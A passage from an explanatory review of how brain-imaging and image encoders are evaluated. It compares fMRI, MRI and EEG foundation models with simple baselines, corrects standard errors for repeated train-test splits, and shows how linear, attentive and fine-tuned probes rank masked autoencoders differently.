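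The other two tests concern what a person was doing or seeing during a 16-second clip. One has 21 task conditions, such as listening to a story or tapping a finger, and the other has 24 categories of picture, such as zebras and pizzas. Both tests use one fixed split, with new people in the test set, and a more flexible "attentive" probe that learns which of the encoder's output vectors to rely on.

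The simple baseline is the set of correlations between the signals of each pair of the 400 regions, 79,800 in all. The scores below are balanced accuracy for traits and plain accuracy for mental states, both in percent. The guessing row gives the score from always choosing the most common class.

| Representation | Autism | ADHD | Alzheimer's | Parkinson's | Sex | Age group | 21 tasks | 24 pictures |
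|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Correlations | 59.8 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.0 | 81.9 | 45.6 | 82.4 | 7.4 |
| BrainLM | 48.5 | 60.2 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 64.9 | 43.8 | 92.5 | 22.3 |
| Brain-JEPA | 52.6 | 59.1 | 62.1 | 56.8 | 49.3 | 28.0 | 73.6 | 9.7 |
| BrainHarmonix-F | 50.4 | 59.9 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 58.4 | 37.0 | 94.4 | 23.8 |
| Brain-Semantoks | 57.3 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 55.1 | 79.2 | 45.7 | 89.8 | 15.3 |
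| SwiFT | 53.7 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 55.8 | 74.5 | 38.1 | 63.6 | 7.7 |
| NeuroSTORM | 53.5 | 61.1 | 66.8 | 53.4 | 82.7 | 56.6 | 70.5 | 12.2 |
| Omni-fMRI | 54.0 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 56.9 | 86.5 | 52.5 | 85.1 | 12.9 |
| CortexMAE, regions | 62.0 | 56.8 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 44.2 | 97.5 | 27.5 |
| CortexMAE, volume | 60.4 | 58.8 | 64.3 | 59.1 | 86.3 | 53.4 | 96.2 | 27.7 |
| CortexMAE, flat map | 61.4 | 59.2 | 62.4 | 58.8 | 87.4 | 47.5 | 98.9 | 31.0 |
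| Video encoder, no fMRI training | 53.3 | 57.7 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 77.7 | 43.2 | 95.8 | 24.3 |

In predicting diagnoses, the ten fMRI encoders beat the correlations in 22 of 40 comparisons and lost the other 18. Their ranking changes from one dataset to the next. On autism and Parkinson's disease, the regional CortexMAE is the best of the ten and BrainLM is the worst. On ADHD, BrainLM ties for second and the regional CortexMAE is the worst. The Parkinson's task is especially hard because the comparison group consists of people who may be in the early stages of the disease.

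Two versions of CortexMAE beat the correlations on all four diagnoses, but mostly by only a point or two. Only Omni-fMRI beats them by a large margin, 12 points on Alzheimer's disease. It takes whole volumes as input, so it may be detecting the brain shrinkage the disease causes.

Encoders that take volumes as input also show the clearest gains over the correlations in predicting age. NeuroSTORM scores highest, but its pretraining data included people from the age dataset. The volume version of CortexMAE scores almost as well, even though its pretraining data included no one over 35 and everyone in the test was at least 36.

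In the tests of mental states, seven of the ten encoders beat the correlations at recognising tasks, and all ten beat them at recognising pictures, though SwiFT's margin on pictures was negligible. The correlations are a weak baseline here because they are computed from 16 time points. With so few, a correlation whose true value is zero has a standard error of about 0.25, so most of the correlation table is noise. On pictures, the correlations did hardly better than guessing.

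The video encoder in the last row is a stronger baseline. It was trained only on ordinary videos, and Lane and colleagues gave it the flat maps as video input. It still identified both tasks and pictures more accurately than all seven fMRI encoders from other groups, so those groups' results are little evidence that pretraining on brain scans helps. CortexMAE beat the video encoder on both tests. CortexMAE's training data included scans of people doing the same tasks, but a version trained only on resting-state scans still reached 97.5% on tasks and 30.8% on pictures.

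Correlations are also hard to beat when the covariate is cognitive ability. In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) predicted a summary of 58 behavioural measures in 955 young adults. Predicted and true scores correlated at 0.39 when the input was the correlations and at 0.003 when it was the embedding from the largest BrainLM. BrainMass, an encoder that takes the correlation table as its input, reached 0.45, but predicting directly from that table gave 0.50.

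Marraffini and colleagues argue that training an encoder to reconstruct fMRI favours the largest sources of variation, such as heartbeat, breathing and head movement, over the weaker patterns related to cognition. As evidence, they fine-tuned BrainLM to preserve correlations between brain regions instead, without using any cognitive scores. Its predictions became about as good as those from the raw correlations.

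Barbano and Wassermann (2026), in *BrainPFN*, likewise write that no brain foundation model has consistently beaten a simple regression on correlations at predicting behaviour, and that most reported gains concern age, sex or diagnosis. Their own model beats that regression when labels are available for 20 or fewer people.

These results make comparisons among encoders harder to interpret. *CoFlu-Brain*, for example, reports an encoder that led on eight of nine tasks, but mainly compares it with four other pretrained encoders, including BrainLM and BrainMass. An encoder could beat BrainLM and BrainMass and still be less useful than the correlations it takes as input.

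### A model that could not see brain activity

The fMRI signal is a fluctuation of only 1–2% in the underlying image, and most of the remaining variation comes from fixed differences in tissue. Lane and colleagues therefore standardise each location's signal over time, which removes the fixed image. They also normalise each frame across space. To measure the effect of these steps, they trained versions of the flat-map encoder without them. All four versions below also put the data on a common overall scale.

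| Normalisation | Age group | Sex | 21 tasks | 24 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each location and each frame | 48.1 | 87.6 | 98.8 | 31.4 |
| Each location only | 50.8 | 87.3 | 97.7 | 26.3 |
| Neither | 40.2 | 79.1 | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| Neither in pretraining, each location when tested | 40.8 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 9.5 |

Without either step, the probe did slightly worse on both mental-state tests than always choosing the most common class. The representation contained almost no usable information about mental state. Yet the same encoder predicted sex with 79.1% balanced accuracy and put people in the right age group 40.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

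Sex and age scores can therefore rank fMRI encoders in the wrong order if the aim is to represent brain activity. BrainLM and BrainHarmonix-F recognise the 21 tasks with over 92% accuracy, but they scored 64.9% and 58.4% on predicting sex, much lower than the encoder that was nearly insensitive to activity.

Some published encoders seem to have the same problem. SwiFT, Brain-JEPA and NeuroSTORM appear to have been pretrained without normalising each location. With their original preprocessing, they scored between 16.9% and 20.7% on the 21 tasks. Normalising each location at test time raised this to between 63.6% and 73.6%, the figures in the main table, but generally lowered the trait scores. NeuroSTORM's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 53.5% on Alzheimer's disease and from 82.7% to 73.5% on sex. Normalised data differ from the data these encoders were trained on, which could lower the scores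 by itself. But the large rise on tasks shows that the encoders still work on normalised data, so the loss of anatomical information probably explains much of the fall in trait scores.

Brain activity may still be related to age or sex. Correlations, which don't depend on a region's average brightness, predicted sex with 81.9% accuracy. But a trait stays the same throughout a recording, so a probe can predict it from anatomy, activity or both, and the score doesn't show which. In the task data, each person contributes clips from many conditions with the same anatomy, so a probe can only tell the conditions apart by something that changes between them.

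### How uncertain an average over 100 splits is

To interpret CortexMAE's lead of a point or two on diagnosis, we need to know how uncertain the scores are. The error bars in BRAINMARKS show how much a score varied when Lane and colleagues repeated the pretraining from different random starting weights. They had such repeats only for CortexMAE and Brain-Semantoks. The bars don't include the uncertainty from testing one particular group of people.

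The spread of the 100 split scores doesn't directly measure that uncertainty either, because every split reuses the same people. If the dataset happens to contain many patients who are easy to recognise, nearly all the splits will score too high. The usual formula for the standard error of an average, $s/\sqrt{J}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $J$ is the number of splits, assumes that the scores are independent. If it were used here, a researcher could make the calculated error as small as desired by running more splits, without recruiting anyone.

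Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose each split's score has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two splits' scores have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average $\bar a$ is

$$\text{Var}(\bar a)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

More splits shrink only the second term. The observed spread is also misleadingly small, because it leaves out the variation that all splits share: the expected value of $s^2$ is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. Substituting this gives

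$$\text{Var}(\bar a)=E[s^2]\left(\frac1J+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is hard to estimate from one dataset. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by assuming that the error on a test person depends on who that person is and on how many people were in the training set, but not on which ones. The scores of two splits are then correlated only because their test sets overlap, and $\rho$ equals the share of people in each test set. The factor $1/J$ in the naive variance becomes $1/J+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the standard error is

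$$s\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

For 100 splits at 80:20, the factor rises from 0.01 to 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, which increases the standard error by $\sqrt{26}$, or about fivefold. If the split scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the naive standard error is 0.5 points and the corrected one is about 2.5. With 10,000 splits, the naive figure would fall to 0.05 points, while the corrected one would stay at about 2.5.

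A rough check on the ADHD dataset, which has 430 people, gives a similar number. If a probe classified each person once, with 60% accuracy in both classes, the standard error of its balanced accuracy would be about 2.4 points. The ten fMRI encoders' scores on ADHD range from 56.8% to 61.1%, a spread of less than two standard errors.

Two encoders tested on the same people share much of this error, so their difference is more certain than either score. The correction can be applied to the differences on each split instead of the scores. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits at 90:10, in which one method leads by 0.025 on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.040. The naive test gives $t=4.42$ and $p=0.00006$, but the corrected test gives $t=1.73$ and $p=0.09$, which is weak evidence. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026) uses the corrected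 test to compare encoders of tissue images and also adjusts the p-values for making six comparisons, far fewer than a benchmark with ten encoders and four diagnoses makes.

In Nadeau and Bengio's simulations, the uncorrected test falsely detected differences far more often than the intended 10% of the time. The corrected test did so about 10% of the time or slightly less. They also found that using more than 15 splits did little to help the corrected test detect real differences.

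The correction is still approximate. *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that it can be too large or too small, depending on how strongly individual people in the training data affect the model. It becomes accurate in large samples when the model is trained to minimise the same loss that the researcher reports, as when a regression is fitted and scored by squared error, but balanced accuracy does not meet that condition.

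Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that repeated splitting can help more than the approximation predicts. They measured the benefit as how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give the same precision. With a fifth of the data in each test set, the approximation limits this factor to 5. In simulations with 200 splits, it was about 5 for ridge regression but 15 for a model that first passes its inputs through random nonlinear functions. These figures leave out variation from training on different people, so they don't directly give a new standard error. But they suggest that the correction is about right for a linear probe such as ridge regression and may be too cautious for some nonlinear ones.

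### Photograph encoders on structural scans

Falconnier and colleagues compared 18 encoders with one another but not with a table of simple features. Eight of the encoders can serve as a similar baseline because they learned only from ordinary photographs. The other ten learned from medical images, in several cases from tens of thousands of 3D brain scans. If training on brain scans teaches an encoder something useful about brains, the encoders trained on them should score higher than the eight trained on photographs.

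The brain-scan encoders mostly did worse than encoders trained on photographs. Falconnier and colleagues ranked the encoders on six tasks: predicting sex, age and diagnosis in each of two studies. DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million photographs, had the best median rank, 2, followed by two other photograph encoders, ConvNeXt (3) and DINO (4). The best medical encoder had a median rank of 5. It was trained to classify 2D images of many organs from RadImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million medical images. It also had the highest score on Alzheimer's disease, a balanced accuracy of 0.857. The photograph encoders and the RadImageNet network tended to beat the others by statistically significant margins, but did not differ strongly from one another.

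At least two of the published ranks must be wrong. Two of the 3D brain encoders, trained with methods called SimCLR and VoCo, have better scores than the brain-age network BrainAgeNext on all six tasks but worse median ranks (16 for SimCLR, against 13 for BrainAgeNext), which is impossible. Judging by its scores, the SimCLR encoder did nearly as well as the RadImageNet network on Alzheimer's disease, at 0.850. The photograph encoders' lead is therefore less uniform than it appears from the ranks, although most of the 3D brain encoders did do worse.

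On Parkinson's disease, all 18 encoders had a balanced accuracy between 0.572 and 0.624, with no significant differences. Falconnier and colleagues attribute the low scores to the scans, which show anatomy but not the loss of dopamine-producing cells that characterises the disease. This is plausible because the same encoders did much better on Alzheimer's disease, which visibly shrinks the brain.

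Even these low scores may be too high. Falconnier and colleagues used the ".632" bootstrap, which gives a weight of 0.368 to the score on the training sample. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on new people and 0.77 on its training sample would get a reported score of 0.632 × 0.50 + 0.368 × 0.77, or 0.60. A linear probe with thousands of weights can easily fit its training sample that well unless the penalty on those weights is strong. Differences in age or sex between patients and healthy people may also have raised the scores, which a baseline using only age and sex would reveal.

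### Why a network trained to predict age did badly on age

BrainAgeNext, a 3D network trained to predict age from brain scans, did worse at that task on PPMI and ADNI than SwinViT, a network trained to classify photographs. BrainAgeNext should have had an advantage because of its training, but its error on PPMI was 7.84 years, over three years more than SwinViT's and not far below the 9.4 years from guessing the mean.

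One possible cause is the layer the vector came from. Many networks compute their final answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden layer. If BrainAgeNext does this and the vector came from that layer, the probe could have used the same weights as the network. It should then have predicted age about as well, unless the penalty or the limited number of people kept it from finding good weights. An earlier layer, or a different way of averaging, could have prevented a linear probe from recovering the network's estimate. Falconnier and colleagues do not compare layers.

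Preprocessing is another possible explanation. Falconnier and colleagues removed the skull from every scan, aligned the scan to a standard brain, clipped extreme intensities, and then adjusted the result to the shape and intensity range each network required. If some step still differed from BrainAgeNext's original pipeline, the network may have received images unlike those it had learned from. They did not test this either. Running the complete network on the same scans, including its original output layer, would help to separate the two explanations. If it estimated age well, that would point to the layer or the probe as the problem. A poor estimate would point to the preprocessing or to a network that doesn't work well on these people.

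Vector length could affect the comparison between photograph encoders and 3D encoders, because the photograph encoders' vectors can have thousands of numbers while the 3D encoders' have about 512. A longer vector can hold more information. It also makes the training sample easier to fit, and a closer fit raises the .632 score. Falconnier and colleagues checked this by shortening the photograph encoders' vectors to about 512 numbers. They report the same pattern but do not show the scores. The check makes length an unlikely explanation for the photograph encoders' lead, but it does little to explain the results of BrainAgeNext, which also did worse than other 3D encoders.

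### Encoders that have learned nothing

Photograph encoders can do well on brain scans without having seen any, but their success doesn't show how much training of any kind helps. To measure that, researchers can probe an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights.

*NeuroAtlas* includes an encoder with random weights, CBraMod, in a benchmark of EEG encoders. One test was to detect epileptic seizures in seven datasets with about 1,400 patients. The score summarises the share of seizures a probe finds at false-alarm rates from 0.1 to 100 an hour. CBraMod with random weights had an average score of 0.44. Most pretrained encoders scored within about 0.05 of that, and only NeuroLM and REVE scored clearly higher, both at 0.55.

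A random network can do this well because its layers still filter and combine the signal in many different ways, and a linear probe can choose the useful combinations. Seizures often produce large, rhythmic waves that survive such processing. When the probes were trained on datasets other than the one being tested, every pretrained encoder lost between a quarter and nearly half of its score. All of them then scored below the random network whose probe had trained on the tested dataset, so having labels from the same hospital or patient group helped more than pretraining did.

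*NeuroAtlas* tested only one architecture with random weights, so 0.44 may be too high or too low a baseline for the other architectures. A fairer test would compare each pretrained encoder with the same architecture with random weights.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, report that their encoder, Neuro-JEPA, did outperform a simple baseline. They trained it on 1.55 million structural scans from nearly 283,000 hospital patients. The baseline was a small convolutional network trained from scratch on each task. Over 41 combinations of task and scan type from 12 public datasets, Neuro-JEPA's average AUC was 3.7% higher than the baseline's, and its error in predicting age was 0.37 years lower. Three earlier brain-scan encoders did not consistently beat the small network.

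Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Neuro-JEPA for these comparisons. Their result therefore shows that pretraining gave the network a better starting point, but it doesn't show that the frozen representation already held the information. Neuro-JEPA also had far more training data than most encoders in the other two benchmarks, and the data came from hospital patients with many different diseases. Pretraining on brain scans can evidently help, but the benefit can't be taken for granted, because earlier encoders failed to beat a small network.

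### Does a lower age error help to detect disease?

Researchers often judge brain-scan encoders by how well they predict age, because almost every dataset records it. Evidence is mixed on whether accurate age prediction indicates a medically useful representation.

In Falconnier and colleagues' results, encoders with much larger age errors were also less accurate at predicting Alzheimer's disease. BrainAgeNext had an age error of 4.59 years on ADNI and a balanced accuracy of 0.713 on the disease, while SwinViT had an error of 3.53 years and a balanced accuracy of 0.813. Among the encoders that predict age well, this relation disappears. The SimCLR encoder had about the same age error as SwinViT, 3.57 years, but its balanced accuracy on the disease was almost four percentage points higher. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs had the lowest age error but was not the best at predicting the disease.

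In brain-age research, a model learns to predict age from healthy people's brain data, and researchers then calculate the brain-age gap, the predicted age minus the true age. A positive gap means the brain looks older than it is, which many take as a sign of poor brain health. *NeuroAtlas* tested whether gaps computed from sleep EEG could separate people with cognitive impairment from healthy people of the same age.

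In most datasets, a model built on hand-designed EEG features predicted age best. Its gaps between predicted and actual age were on average 1.99 years larger in the impaired group, but they separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.592. NeuroLM reached the same AUC, although pretrained EEG encoders generally predicted age less accurately than the feature-based model. *NeuroAtlas* also reports that encoders with very different age errors did not always differ in how well their gaps detected impairment.

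The AUC is low because the gaps vary so much among people in the same group. If the gaps are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each group, and the group averages differ by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

An AUC of 0.592 and a difference of 1.99 years imply a standard deviation of about 6 years. A more accurate model that halved this to 3 years would raise the AUC to 0.68 if the difference between the groups stayed the same. But the difference could shrink along with the error, because a model can become more accurate by relying on signs of age that disease doesn't affect. A model that predicted everyone's age exactly would give every patient a gap of zero.

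## Masked autoencoders for images: how the choice of probe changes the ranking

Both brain-scan benchmarks relied mainly on linear probes, although BRAINMARKS used an attentive probe for mental states. A different probe can rank the same encoders differently. In the best-known example, from 2021, a masked autoencoder for photographs scored below a leading rival under a linear probe but above it after fine-tuning.

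### The reversal

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) used a vision transformer as the encoder. This network cuts a photograph into 196 square patches and outputs one vector per patch, plus a summary vector for the whole image. During training they hid 75% of the patches. The encoder processed the rest, and a small decoder predicted the missing pixels.

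"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" compared the masked autoencoder with MoCo v3, a contrastive encoder. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one photograph and different vectors to different photographs. Both encoders had the same architecture, with 24 blocks of layers and about 300 million parameters. The task was to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.28 million labelled training examples.

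Under a linear probe, the masked autoencoder reached 73.5% accuracy and MoCo v3 reached 77.6%. After fine-tuning, the masked autoencoder led with 84.9% to MoCo v3's 84.1%. "Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" also reports results for partial fine-tuning, in which only the last few blocks are trained.

| Blocks fine-tuned | Masked autoencoder | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear probe) | 73.5 | 77.6 |
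| 1 | 81.0 | 79.9 |
| 2 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| 4 | 84.2 | 81.6 |
| 6 | 84.4 | 81.9 |
| 12 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| 18 | 84.7 | 83.8 |
| 24 (all) | 84.9 | 84.1 |

The masked autoencoder moves ahead as soon as one block can change, and its lead is largest at four blocks.

Fine-tuned scores depend much less on pretraining than linear scores do. He and colleagues trained the same network on the labels from random starting weights, and it reached 82.5%. Masked autoencoder pretraining added 2.4 points to that score, and MoCo v3 pretraining added 1.6.

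Kaiming He and colleagues call linear and fine-tuned results "largely uncorrelated", but they base this on variants of their own model, whose fine-tuned scores often hardly differed. Deepening the decoder from one block to eight raised linear accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy stayed at 84.8–84.9%. They suggest that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in rebuilding pixels, and that a deeper decoder takes over that work, leaving the encoder's output more useful for recognising objects. The decoder's depth matters less with fine-tuning, which can adapt the encoder's last layers.

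### Information spread over patches

A linear probe needs one vector per image, usually the summary vector or the average of the patch vectors. Averaging can dilute the useful information. If a bird covers 10 of the 196 patches, it contributes only about 5% of the average.

Contrastive training applies its loss directly to the summary vector, so the network learns to collect there what distinguishes one photograph from another. A masked autoencoder's loss applies only to the predicted patches. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) measured where the summary vector gets its information. In the masked autoencoder, it drew almost equally on all 196 patches, much as a plain average does. In contrastive encoders, it concentrated on fewer patches. Fine-tuning the masked autoencoder also made its summary vector more selective.

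An attentive probe learns which patches to use. Let $x_1,\dots,x_N$ be the patch vectors of one image. The probe has $M$ learned vectors $u_1,\dots,u_M$, called queries, and each query gives every patch a weight:

$$a_{ji}=\frac{e^{u_j^\top x_i}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N}e^{u_j^\top x_l}}\qquad\qquad y_j=V_j\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{ji}\,x_i$$

Each query's weights add up to 1, and a patch gets more weight the better it matches the query. A learned matrix $V_j$ then maps the weighted average to a shorter vector $y_j$. The probe concatenates $y_1,\dots,y_M$ and passes the result to a linear classifier. If a query is all zeros, every patch gets the same weight and the weighted average becomes a plain average.

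Przewięźlikowski and colleagues used the simplest version, with one query and no matrix. On a smaller masked autoencoder (87 million parameters), it raised accuracy from 67.8% with the summary vector to 71.6%. MoCo v3 stayed at 75.1%, so better pooling closed about half the gap between the two models. CAPI, a newer masked model without a summary vector, gained more, rising from 76.2% with plain averaging to 82.4%.

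Psomas, Christopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, compared more than a dozen ways of pooling the patches. The formula above is their method, efficient probing. With 32 queries, it reached 75.6% on the smaller masked autoencoder, against 67.7% for a linear probe and 83.6% for fine-tuning. The linear probe has 0.8 million adjustable weights, the efficient probe 1.4 million and the fine-tuned network 87 million.

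The extra weights don't explain the gain. A version with 48 queries and a much shorter output had about 200,000 weights, roughly a quarter as many as the linear probe, and still reached 70.3%. Psomas and colleagues also made one query at a time weight all patches equally. Accuracy fell most when that query had concentrated on the object in the photograph, which supports the explanation that averaging dilutes useful patches.

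Attentive probing also helps with earlier layers. On the output of the encoder's sixth block, out of 12, the linear probe's accuracy was 45.8% and the attentive probe's was 69.6%. The attentive probe did slightly better on the tenth block than on the last, as expected if the last layers specialise in reconstructing pixels.

### Information that a weighted sum cannot read

A linear probe can fail even when a single vector contains all the information needed to predict an attribute. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the attribute is the sign of $z_1z_2$. The attribute is positive when the two numbers have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, so the representation determines it completely.

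A linear probe computes $w_1z_1+w_2z_2$. Reversing the signs of both numbers reverses this sum but leaves the attribute unchanged. Within each class, the sum is therefore as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size, and its AUC is exactly 0.5 for any choice of weights. Logistic regression fits weights close to zero and gives everyone a probability of about 50%. (A line that cuts off one corner of the plane would classify 62.5% of cases correctly, but the logistic loss is lowest at zero weights, so the fit doesn't find that line.)

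A small neural network can solve the problem exactly, because

$$|z_1+z_2|-|z_1-z_2|$$

always has the same sign as $z_1z_2$. Each absolute value takes two units of the common kind that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so four hidden units are enough. Trained on a few thousand examples, such a network should be nearly perfect. A linear probe would be too if the encoder also output the product $z_1z_2$ as a third number, although this adds no information.

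The masked autoencoder's representation may be partly like this. When Kaiming He and colleagues fine-tuned only the second half of its last block, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 79.1%. That half is a small nonlinear network that processes each patch's vector separately, so better pooling across patches can't explain the gain. Differences in training procedure between linear probing and fine-tuning may account for part of it.

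An attentive probe is itself nonlinear because its attention weights depend on the image, so its advantage over a linear probe doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations.

### Scaling and penalties

Two encoders can hold the same information in equally linear form and still get different scores. Suppose encoder B's vector is $Ax$, where $x$ is encoder A's vector and $A$ is an invertible matrix that rescales or mixes the numbers. For any weights $w$ on A's vector, the weights $A^{-\top}w$ on B's vector give the same predictions:

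$$(A^{-\top}w)^\top Ax=w^\top x$$

An unpenalised linear probe can therefore reach the same lowest loss on both encoders. If there are enough people to determine the weights, its predictions will also be the same.

A ridge probe penalises $\lVert w\rVert^2$ for encoder A but $\lVert A^{-\top}w\rVert^2$ for encoder B, so the same predictions can have very different penalties. For example, an encoder might output a single number for each of 200 people, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with age. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weight by $S/(S+\alpha)$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared inputs, which is 200 in this case. With $\alpha=100$, the probe keeps two-thirds of the weight and has an $R^2$ of about 0.57. If another encoder outputs the same number divided by 10, $S$ falls to 2, the probe keeps only 2% of its least-squares weight, and $R^2$ drops to about 0.02.

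Tuning $\alpha$ would fix this example, because dividing every input by 10 has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by 100. Tuning can't fully fix a representation in which the useful numbers are small and the useless ones large, because an $\alpha$ low enough for the probe to use the small numbers also lets it overfit the large ones. Standardising each number solves that problem, but it doesn't help when each number mixes useful information with other information. If age depends on a small difference between two highly correlated numbers, the probe needs large weights of opposite sign, which the penalty discourages. An encoder that output the difference as a separate number would score better.

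Scaling can matter in practice even without a penalty. On large datasets, researchers usually train the probe in small steps for a fixed time, so training may stop before reaching the lowest loss. Psomas and colleagues added a learned matrix to a probe that used plain averages. Two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so the matrix didn't expand what the probe could compute, but accuracy still rose from 66.7% to 68.0%.

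Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, tested probes with and without standardised inputs. Standardising made no difference for some encoders, such as DINO, but greatly helped others, especially masked models. A benchmark that skips this step can therefore rank masked models too low.

### How well the rankings agree

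Psomas and colleagues list scores from four methods for five encoders of the same size, all pretrained on ImageNet. MAE, which is He and colleagues' masked autoencoder, and SimMIM both predict hidden pixels. BEiT v2 predicts more abstract codes for the hidden patches. DINO learns by matching altered copies of a photograph, and iBOT combines this with masking.

| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
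|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |
| iBOT | 77.0 | 78.7 | 79.2 | 84.0 |
| DINO | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| MAE | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| SimMIM | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 83.8 |

The linear and attentive probes give the same ranking of the five encoders. BEiT v2 falls from first to third with nearest neighbours, and DINO falls from third to last with fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuned scores span only 2.2 points, compared with 27.5 for the linear probe. They also come from the encoders' original papers, which used different training settings, so their order is uncertain.

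In Psomas and colleagues' results, attentive probing narrows the gaps between models more clearly than it changes their ranking. DINO's lead over MAE falls from 9.6 points with the linear probe to 2.2 with the attentive one. The paper emphasises the changes in ranking, but its two main examples are weak. MAE overtakes BYOL, which learns without masking, but BYOL used a different architecture with less than a third as many parameters. CAPI overtakes CLIP, an encoder trained on images with captions, by only 83.6% to 83.4%.

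Across 26 encoders, Marks and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between linear and nearest-neighbour scores on standardised vectors. Fine-tuning agreed least with the other methods, with an average correlation of 0.79. Linear probing on ImageNet was the best overall predictor of how the encoders would rank on eleven other datasets, with an average correlation of 0.85. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the ImageNet labels was the best predictor of which encoder would do best when fine-tuned on other data.

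Marks and colleagues attribute the gap between linear and fine-tuned scores mainly to architecture. DINO and MoCo v3 each have transformer and convolutional versions, and the transformers gained more from fine-tuning. Architecture may explain much of the pattern across the 26 encoders, but not the reversal that He and colleagues found, because both of their encoders were transformers of the same size.

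Linear probes can also underrate masked autoencoders trained on data other than photographs. In *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra*, Davalas, Levantinos and colleagues (2026) trained one on Raman spectra, which are used to identify substances by how they scatter laser light. A linear probe did worse than fine-tuning on nine of eleven prediction tasks, and an attentive probe beat the linear probe on ten of the eleven.

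Fine-tuning doesn't always score higher than a linear probe. In *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder called INCEPT on about 11,000 hours of EEG from one hospital. When it was tested on detecting abnormal recordings, its balanced accuracy was 81.71% with a linear probe and 80.95% after fine-tuning. Another EEG encoder, CBraMod, showed a similar drop. Dou and colleagues think the frozen representation already suited the task, whose recordings came from the same hospital, so fine-tuning may have fitted peculiarities of the training recordings. The difference is small, and the best encoder was usually the same with both methods. INCEPT ranked first among recent EEG encoders on 26 of 30 linear-probe scores and 24 of 30 fine-tuned scores.

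### Choosing a probe

Linear probes take little compute to fit on saved vectors, and the penalty strength is often the only setting to tune. With a penalty, the loss has a single minimum, so repeated runs on the same data give the same answer. More flexible probes can be less consistent. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found that the accuracy of the same classifier could vary by about 8% between training runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions.

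The case for a simple probe is stronger when the dataset is small. Psomas and colleagues found that attentive probing worked well with 5% of the ImageNet labels, but 5% is still about 64,000 photographs, and many brain-scan datasets have a few hundred people. Their 32-query probe has about 600,000 more weights than a linear probe. A single-query probe has fewer than 800 more and may be a better choice for such datasets. With 1% of ImageNet, or about 13 photographs per category, Przewięźlikowski and colleagues raised the masked autoencoder's accuracy from 39.1% to 48.3% by using a single query.

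Using only a linear probe can be criticised for favouring encoders whose information happens to be in linear form. Zhou and Srikumar argue that a representation should be judged by the accuracy and complexity of its best classifier, and that the best classifier may differ between representations. To avoid choosing a classifier, they group the training examples into clusters that each contain one label and don't overlap with clusters of other labels. If there are as many clusters as labels, linear boundaries can separate the labels perfectly.

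They applied this to the grammatical category of words, which has 17 labels. Four of five language models gave 17 clusters, but the fifth, RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487. A linear classifier could still fit 99.97% of RoBERTa-large's training examples, so a representation can fail a strict test of linearity and disadvantage a linear probe only slightly.

The best probe depends on how people will use the encoder. A clinic that plans to fit a regression to saved vectors needs the linear score, because the regression can't use information that a linear probe misses. A team with enough labels to fine-tune should compare fine-tuned encoders. Researchers who want to compare what the representations contain can run both kinds of probe. If an encoder ranks higher only with the flexible probe, its representation may contain information that the linear probe can't extract, or the flexible probe may have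 learned the task from the labels.

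## Control tasks: telling what the representation holds from what the probe learns

A flexible probe with enough labels may score well mainly because it has itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained the same kind of probe on labels chosen at random, which there is no reason to expect a language model to represent. If the probe can learn those too, its success on the real labels is weaker evidence about the representation.

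### A random label for every word

The representations came from ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces three vectors for each word in a sentence. The layer 0 vector depends only on the word itself, while the layer 1 and 2 vectors also depend on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The training set had 39,832 sentences.

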